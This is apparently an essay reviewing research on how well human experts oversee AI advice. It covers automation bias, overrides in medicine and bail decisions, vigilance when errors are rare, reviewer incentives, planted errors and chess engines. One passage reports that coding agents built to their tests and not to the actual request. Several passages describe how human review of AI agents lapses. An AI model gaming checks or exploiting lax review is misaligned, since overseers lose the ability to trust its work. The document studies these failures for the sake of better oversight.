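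Vinas and colleagues point out that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, they had no reason to think the AI was unvalidated, and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have strong reasons not to. This justifies their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which were supposed to reflect what they had observed. No group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from the AI. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in lay people. A physician with real patients would know more about the disease, but would often wait months for an outcome or never learn it.

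### When wrong advice comes from a language model

A language model can explain its answer, which may help a physician find a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 44 physicians trained in using AI to receive either error-free or flawed recommendations. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

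The trial shows that wrong recommendations considerably worsened the performance even of physicians with AI training. It provides less evidence about whether physicians can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, since those in the error-free group could have scored well by accepting every recommendation. It also didn't test whether the model's reasoning made its errors more persuasive, which would require showing some physicians the same wrong diagnosis without the reasoning.

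In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians did better when they received case-specific warnings. The 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the case ratings produced the gain, the physicians were relying on other models to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

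Explanations from older AI systems have not reliably helped people tell good advice from bad either. Four of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues included 16 versions of advice with additional information, such as highlighted words, heatmaps or examples. The researchers found no clear overall improvement from these additions. In one of the dermatology datasets, adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis did not further improve accuracy. These explanations were much less fluent than a paragraph from a current language model, so they are weak evidence about how persuasive such a paragraph would be.

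### Does a better AI make its errors harder to recognise?

When an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, and the errors it still makes may be harder for experts to see. These two changes have different consequences, but people sometimes combine them when they argue that experts lose their ability to judge AI advice as the AI improves.

A given amount of discrimination is less useful when the AI makes fewer errors, though fewer errors do not in themselves reduce discrimination. When the 80% expert and the 95% AI from the earlier example disagree, the AI is right in 190 of 230 cases and wrong in 40. If the expert has a d′ of 0.4, as in the pooled datasets, her best option is to accept virtually all the advice. If she has a d′ of 2 and sets her threshold well, she can catch about 24 of the 40 errors while also rejecting about 7 correct answers.

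If developers eliminate the obvious errors first, the remaining ones are harder to see on average. Suppose an expert catches 80% of the AI's errors on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. An older AI makes 100 errors on easy cases and 50 on hard ones, so she catches 95 of 150, or 63%. A newer AI makes 10 errors on easy cases and 40 on hard ones. She now catches 20 of 50, or 40%, although her skill on each kind of case has not changed. If the improvement had removed easy and hard errors in equal proportion, she would still catch 63%.

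The ten datasets provide good evidence that AI errors tend to fall on cases people find hard. The tie-breakers never saw the AI's answer, so their decisions reflect only how difficult the cases were. They were right in 71% of cases where the first person had been wrong and the AI right, but in only 47% of cases where the first person had been right and the AI wrong. One would expect the second group to be easier, since another person had already solved those cases. Xu and colleagues found that lay people's errors overlap with AI errors, which fits this pattern. But both findings describe AI systems at one point in time and do not show whether the overlap grows as systems improve.

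Comparing studies does not settle the question. The specialists who were best at telling correct advice from incorrect advice had the most accurate AI, which was right on 95% of ear images, while dermatologists advised by an AI with about 80% accuracy could barely tell the difference. But the studies used different cases, readers and procedures, and the study of ear images excluded cases on which experts disagreed. Experiments with planted errors are also poorly suited to the question, because researchers chose which answers to make wrong, and those errors may not resemble the ones a better model would make. The trials with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 cannot serve as a before-and-after comparison for the same reason, and also because they tested different groups of physicians under different conditions.

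Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the AI's accuracy in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*. According to ecancer's *High accuracy AI improves lung cancer detection*, 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. In a second session, they read the same X-rays with help from either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy AI, without knowing there were two. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* reports that readers changed their determinations more often with the better AI (67% against 59%), and that their expertise had no significant effect on how well they performed with help.

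Readers may have changed their minds more often with the better AI because they noticed it was better. But this could also have happened without their noticing, if they accepted correct advice more readily than incorrect advice from either system, because more of the better AI's advice was correct. Testing whether the better AI's errors were harder to recognise would require comparing how often readers accepted wrong advice from each system, and how difficult those cases were for readers without help.

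None of these studies followed the same experts as one model replaced another. A study that did so would have to use errors the models actually made, record the experts' own answers before they saw the advice, and report separately how often they accepted correct and incorrect advice. It could then compare errors on equally difficult cases, and show the same errors with and without the model's reasons, to find out whether experts struggled with the cases or with the model's arguments. This gets harder as models improve, since researchers would need about 5,000 cases to collect 50 errors from an AI that is right 99% of the time.

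## Do experts make results worse when they overrule a more accurate AI?

Researchers can test whether experts' overrides help without knowing how experts recognise errors. They can compare the results of people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who see the AI's advice before making the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three results. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

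People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than people alone. In those, people with AI help scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. When people alone did better than the AI, its help raised their scores by 0.46. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these figures mostly describe people reviewing an AI's output.

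Even when the AI outperformed people, those who had its help scored 0.74 higher than those who worked alone. On average, they followed the AI enough to improve but not enough to match it, so their overrides made results worse only compared with using the AI's answers unchanged.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, crowd workers received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time, both on identifying birds and on spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, although they did not test this directly.

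These averages cover crowd workers and students as well as doctors, and the results varied enormously between experiments. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks with a fixed set of answers, and few of the systems were generative. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the better of two scores, chosen after the experiment, and chance sometimes decides which score is higher.

The loss persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments and extract their results from 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help scored 0.35 lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Without outliers, the gap was 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest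 models.

### Radiologists and bail judges

Studies of professionals doing their usual work provide better evidence about experts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the reference standard. Yu and colleagues' finding that experience did not predict who benefits from AI comes from the same data, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

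The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The AI's estimates improved their readings when it was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Most of the radiologists would have matched the specialists more closely by copying the AI.

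The radiologists still had useful information to add. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologists' and the AI's estimates would score 0.88 at telling diseased from healthy cases (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists did not achieve this modest gain.

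*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

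These overrides are hard to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and lenient judges released nearly everyone, so their cases indicate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. By this measure, a judge would do worse only if she picked the wrong people, not merely because she was stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

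On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates or new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. An arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. They also cite earlier research which found that hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

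### Doctors with AI

A 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, summarises three of the medical trials that have compared doctors alone, doctors with AI and the AI alone. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians on diagnosis (2024) and with 92 physicians on patient management decisions (2025). McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians difficult published cases and counted how often their ten suggested diagnoses included the right one, with and without a medical version of Google's PaLM 2. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much of the AI's lead the doctors made up by using it.

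| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The 2025 management trial is the best counter-evidence, because doctors with AI almost matched the AI alone. It shows that doctors can keep an AI's advantage, but not that they can add to it, since they did not beat the AI. The diagnosis trial with GPT-4 does not prove that doctors rejected good advice. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks, so some doctors may never have seen the answer that the AI gave when it worked alone.

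All three trials used models from 2023, and the cases were tidier than a real patient's records. For five other studies, some with newer models, the comment gives separate scores for doctors and AI but none for the two together. In one of them, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management decisions and physicians scored 34%. With a gap that large, doctors using the AI could close most of it and still score well below the AI alone.

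*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) recorded how doctors responded to each piece of AI advice. In the study, 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI. Tissue samples had confirmed the right answers. The published counts for 1,034 decisions imply that the endoscopists were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI was right 85% of the time.

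The experts improved less than the non-experts. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 74%, while the non-experts' rose from 68% to 75%. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, experts adopted its answer in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). Experts were also no better at resisting the AI's mistakes. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, experts gave up their answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%).

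Roser and colleagues also report that experts abandoned a correct diagnosis more often than non-experts when the AI was also right (p = 0.042). This happened in only 11 decisions, five of them by experts. The reported p-value matches a comparison of 5 of the 21 changes experts made when the AI was right with 6 of the 76 non-experts made. An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.06. The researchers interpret these changes as aversion to algorithms, but some may be ordinary variation between two viewings, as in the study of ear images.

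The endoscopists ended up wrong when the AI was right 165 times, and right when the AI was wrong 55 times, so only a quarter of their overrides were right. In 154 of the 165 wrong overrides, they had kept their own wrong answer rather than abandoned a right one. Their catch rate was about 1.9 times their false-override rate, far below the 5.7 times they needed to improve on an AI of this accuracy. Roser and colleagues estimate that always following the AI would have made about 16% more decisions correct, but that leaves out the 55 correct overrides that would have been lost. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points.

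### Why experts overrule

Experts may overrule a better AI because they trust their own judgement too much, rather than because they dislike machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

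The medical studies fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. Only 16% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought the AI was inaccurate, but as a group they still gave it too little weight. In the Barrett's study, experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right. When Roser and colleagues interviewed the endoscopists, many could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said only that it "did not feel right". The study included only four experts, so it cannot show that confidence caused the difference.

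Outside medicine, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* found that participants resisted the AI partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies. It also describes an earlier experiment in which software detected lies with 69% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule the software, and even when they could only adjust its answers within set limits.

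A second mistake is to treat the AI's opinion as independent when it rests on the same evidence as one's own. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two with the equation

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds from her own reading).

Someone who combines the AI's evidence with her own correctly gives both full weight, so b and d equal 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to hers. In the experiment, d was close to 1 but b was smaller, so the radiologists underweighted the AI's evidence. They also treated it as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

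Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that leaves her at even odds on whether a patient has a disease. The AI also reports that the disease is likely, and taken alone its report would multiply the odds by 4. If the report is based entirely on the same shadow, it adds nothing and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as new evidence, she moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), the odds double and she moves to 67%. By the usual measure she has then given the AI too little weight, although she has still moved too far towards it.

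A radiologist who only underweights the AI gains less from its help than she could, but she never does worse than she would alone. If she neglects the overlap, she can do worse than if she had never seen the AI's advice. Neglecting the overlap helps explain why uncertain AI estimates reduced accuracy, although it explains the AI's harmful influence better than it explains overrides.

Accountability can lead experts to follow an AI or to overrule it. A judge may be blamed publicly if someone they release commits a crime, while a needless detention usually attracts less attention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges could share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm.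 If so, a judge who expects to be blamed anyway has a motive to override a lenient recommendation, though the study did not test that directly.

More scrutiny of experts does not necessarily improve their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. Bonuses for accuracy also made little difference in radiology, where AI assistance had similar effects on participants with and without them.

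### The broken leg

People usually defend overrides with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema almost every week. If an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, she should ignore the formula, because it leaves out this decisive fact. To beat the formula overall, she needs only to recognise the exceptional case and follow the formula in the others.

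The bail study is the best evidence here that experts can gain from facts an algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group of judges' decisions from the information the original algorithm used. The best judges did better than the decisions predicted for them, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions. The other judges did worse than their predicted decisions, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

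In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on formally noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such a vivid event can feel like a good reason to overrule the algorithm, even though it is almost no evidence about the current defendant.

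None of these studies counted how often an expert had a decisive fact. Ten percent of judges beat the algorithm, but their advantage may have come from many weak clues rather than decisive facts. In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists correctly overruled the AI in about 5% of all decisions, but they watched the same videos the AI analysed, so most of these successes probably came from reading the images better. The clinical histories available to radiologists are closer to Meehl's example, but they improved average accuracy only slightly. Together, the findings show that experts have useful private information but override the AI far more often than that information justifies.

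It would also be hard to reserve overrides for the best experts. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and had similar years of experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates were usually too imprecise to identify which judges were in the top 10%.

### Changing how experts and AI work together

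In most experiments, a person and an AI do the same task and the person settles any disagreement. Assigning them separate parts of the task in advance may avoid some of the losses, but only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this. In those three, people and AI together scored 0.22 higher than the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

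The 2026 analysis of generative AI also found better results where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031). But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. They treat the result as a reason to run controlled trials.

Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to estimate which arrangement would work best, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was better to leave the diagnosis to the AI alone, or to a radiologist who had not seen its estimate, than to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment, the best arrangement would have given them AI help in many more cases.

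## Do reviewers keep looking when errors become rare?

In most of the experiments so far, people examined every case, and the AI was wrong in at least one case in twenty. In daily work, a reviewer may read a hundred correct answers between errors. By then she may have stopped checking closely and can miss an error she would have recognised immediately if she had looked. More training in her subject would not help, because she already knows enough to catch the error.

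Psychologists have studied this problem mostly without AI, by asking people to find rare targets in images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the best-known experiment in 2005, using simulated baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

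Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily work than in that session. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. Screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An AI that is right 99.6% of the time would therefore make errors about as rarely as a mammographer sees cancer.

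### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (by about 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed (0.13, which could be chance). Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The size of this increase in reluctance is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

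Some of this reluctance is sensible. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would make the fewest mistakes by flagging 84% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. If only 1% were wrong, she would make the fewest by flagging about 10% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. But if 1% are wrong and missing an error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should flag about 58% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. Missing most rare errors is therefore a failure only when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening.

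People also search less as targets become rarer. In the experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they looked at fewer objects in each image. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Someone who answers "nothing there" without looking will report fewer real targets and fewer false ones, so lapses of attention can produce statistics much like those produced by a higher threshold for reporting a target.

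The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because each confirmed "nothing there" reminded them how rare targets were. In some of the experiments they review, on spotting cancerous blood cells and road hazards, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they received such feedback. If reviewing AI works the same way, a programmer who sees the AI's code run correctly all day should lose vigilance faster than a radiologist who seldom learns how a case turned out, though nobody appears to have tested this.

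### Automation complacency

A usually reliable system has already done the work, which gives a reviewer of AI another reason to stop looking. *Automation complacency* means monitoring such a system less carefully than the risk of failure requires. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain it by how people divide their attention. It appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time, and they shift attention to those tasks because the system seems to need it least. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not stop it.

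*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. Agents repeatedly ask users to approve their next action, and users who approve one harmless request after another stop reading the requests. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, including studies of coders, and it does not test how many dangerous requests people approve.

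### The price of careful review

Employers could pay people to stay careful, but Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) derive a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose a firm cannot see how carefully a reviewer works. It sees only whether the final answer is right, and it pays her a bonus B for each right answer. If she accepts the AI's answer unread, she earns the bonus with probability A, the AI's accuracy. If she checks carefully, which costs her effort worth e, she also catches a share c of the AI's errors. Her chance of earning the bonus then rises by (1 − A)c, so checking pays for her only if

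B ≥ e / [(1 − A)c].

The table assumes that a careful check takes $1 worth of her effort and catches 80% of errors. The last two columns show how much harm an error must do before the firm gains from paying for review.

| AI accuracy | Bonus needed per right answer | Harm needed if the firm can see her effort | Harm needed if it can only reward right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.50 | $12.50 | about $150 |
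| 99% | $125 | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 99.9% | $1,250 | $1,250 | about $1.56 million |

The check itself never costs more than $1. But the reviewer would earn nearly all of the bonuses without checking, so the firm pays her mostly for the AI's accuracy. When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger and there are a tenth as many errors to catch, so each error must do about a hundred times as much harm to justify review.

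A firm can therefore rationally give up on review that would be worth the effort. If an error does $1,000 of harm and the AI is 99% accurate, a check that takes $1 of effort prevents $8 of harm on average, but the firm would have to pay about $125 to get it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, adds that firms may also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

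Review is much cheaper when errors are concentrated. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers. If the errors could be anywhere, the firm has to offer the $125 bonus on every answer and pays about $125,000 to catch eight of them. If all 10 fall within a recognisable group of 50 answers, the error rate in that group is 20%, a bonus of $6.25 is enough, and the firm catches the same eight for about $300. An AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to supervise than one with the same number of errors spread evenly, as long as reviewers know where the weaknesses are, which they may have to relearn with each new model.

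The paradox arises only if the firm can reward the reviewer but cannot fine her. With a 99% accurate AI, a fine of $125 per missed error would also make checking worthwhile for her, and a careful reviewer would expect to lose only 25 cents per answer. Malpractice liability works somewhat like such a fine, but it applies only to errors that someone later discovers.

Yin and colleagues also prove that more complicated rewards for accuracy cannot solve the problem, but their proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A firm that knows its AI is 99% accurate could pay $225 for each batch of 100 answers with no errors left in it. A careful reviewer would earn that 82% of the time and a careless one 37% of the time, which is enough of a difference to make care worthwhile. The firm would pay a careful reviewer about $1.84 per answer on average, but it would still need a way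 to find out whether all 100 answers were right.

The model also assumes that a careful reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Yin and colleagues tested their proposals on simulated reviewers who respond to pay as the theory predicts, but real experts may care more about patients or their reputation than about bonuses. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, bonuses for accuracy made little difference, though the AI made far too many errors for the experiment to test the paradox.

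### Shortcuts in supervising AI agents

Software developers already have to decide how much of an AI's work to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent work and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. They complained that agents wrote a lot of code, that other people's code was slow to read, and that each correction meant reading everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

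So they used shortcuts. Several judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming it had followed the plan. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when it used tools they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after deciding that every line "looked legit". This developer had read all the code but may not have known enough to recognise a mistake.

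A shortcut is useful only insofar as it tracks what the reviewer cares about. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to rebuild a working data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. The agents learned the names of any of the 222 tests they failed, but never saw the tests themselves. The tests ran on a demonstration application that used the library. Such an application can work correctly even if the library is incomplete, so the researchers also audited the library. They conclude that agents deliver what people check instead of what they asked for.

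One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. That agreement is much less reassuring if the agents share blind spots.

The interviews describe how developers review but don't measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks that were fairly easy to check. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it behaved. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, most of them very experienced. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 wanted to check in only at key milestones. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that putting a human in the loop does not ensure oversight of agents.

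### Planting errors

The main remedy is to plant errors for reviewers to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns that the threat was a test and whether she caught it. Airports can measure how many planted threats each screener finds, and frequent tests may keep screeners expecting threats.

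Laboratory trials of similar ideas have been only moderately encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It placed short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback between longer periods in which targets were rare and people received none. It also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not increase the share of cancers found, compared with having two people screen each image.

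Planted errors can cause enough extra false alarms to outweigh their benefit. Suppose they raise the share of AI errors a reviewer catches from 50% to 70%, but also raise the share of correct answers she wrongly overrides from 0.5% to 2%. If the AI is 99% accurate, she corrects two more errors per 1,000 cases but overrides about 15 more correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does more than about seven times as much harm as an overridden correct answer. Feedback can also cause false alarms, as in a mammography experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, where exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one.

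Yin and colleagues instead propose solving the pay problem with planted errors. A firm replaces, say, 5% of the AI's answers with wrong ones, choosing cases where the firm knows the right answer, and pays the reviewer $25 for each planted error she corrects. If careful checking catches 80% of them, she can expect to earn $1 per answer checked, enough to cover her effort. Her pay no longer depends on the AI's accuracy, because the firm decides how many errors to plant. The firm also has to pay to create the errors, and must remove any she misses before someone acts on them.

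This works only if she can't spot the planted errors without doing the work. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's correct answers or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. Corrected mistakes are realistic, but they include only those that somebody was able to recognise.

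Neither method can easily produce the errors that matter most when the AI is better than the people writing the tests. A specialist can invent only mistakes that she understands, and a collection of past mistakes comes partly from older, weaker models. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, a reviewer caught 63% of an older AI's errors but only 40% of a newer one's. An employer who tested her with the older AI's errors would greatly overestimate how well she supervises the newer one. Planted errors can therefore show that she is still looking, but not that she could recognise the newer AI's mistakes.

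Mistakes found only later, through a biopsy or a software failure, would make harder tests because reviewers had already missed them. But these mistakes accumulate slowly when the AI is very accurate, and its successor will no longer make some of them.

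## What became of expert checking in chess and Go?

Testing whether experts can recognise the mistakes of an AI that outperforms them requires a way to prove that the AI was mistaken. In chess and Go, the result of the game can prove it, and both games have long records to study. Chess players have lived with machines that can beat them since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

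### Amateurs with engines

A year after his defeat, Kasparov launched "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Those matches could not show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone, because no engine played alone. The freestyle tournaments that followed in 2005 made this comparison possible because people, engines and any mixture of the two could enter.

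ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the tournament with three ordinary computers. Their win made the format famous. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human partner and computers of his own. Some of the grandmasters they competed against had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. By the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about 0.3% of the points without help. Two Hydra machines, built specially for chess with 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

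The winners were ordinary chess players but experienced users of engines, according to their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of online engine games. They had also learned how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, and that engines tended to miss consequences just beyond their search depth. For each move they usually picked three or fewer candidates, analysed different lines separately, and compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. People often retell their win as proof that amateurs with a good method can beat both experts and supercomputers, but this account makes them sound less like amateurs.

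They also sometimes overruled the engines. In their decisive win against Dobrov, nearly every engine rated a pawn move highest, but they moved their queen to make Dobrov's centre pawns harder to advance. A few moves later, one engine still rated Dobrov's position slightly better. Their advantage came partly from what they knew about chess, but much of it came from what they knew about the engines.

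The final was also very close, with one win and three draws. Days earlier, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world, and one lost game is a poor reason to abandon that view. Later winners had either more powerful hardware or more chess skill. A team running Hydra won the second tournament. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master (the title below grandmaster) who wrote the engine Rybka, won the third, and the sixth with his wife, also an International Master.

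By that sixth tournament, in 2007, engines playing alone had almost caught up. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine with no human partner finished first of 112 participants in the main event. It came sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). People with engines could still win in those years, but the teams used different engines and hardware, so the results don't show how much the human partners contributed.

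### When nobody can win

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days to think about each move and may use any engine. In the first world championship final, which began in 1950, 26% of games were draws, according to the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The share was 54% in the final that began in 1999, 88% in the one that began in 2011 and 93% in the one that began in 2017.

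Wins have since become even rarer. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports one ordinary decisive game out of 120 in the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, after setting aside forfeits and a clerical error. The 33rd final produced 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins followed the death of one of the players. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that ten players shared the title. His 2026 report adds that 54% of the games in the 34th final have finished, all as draws.

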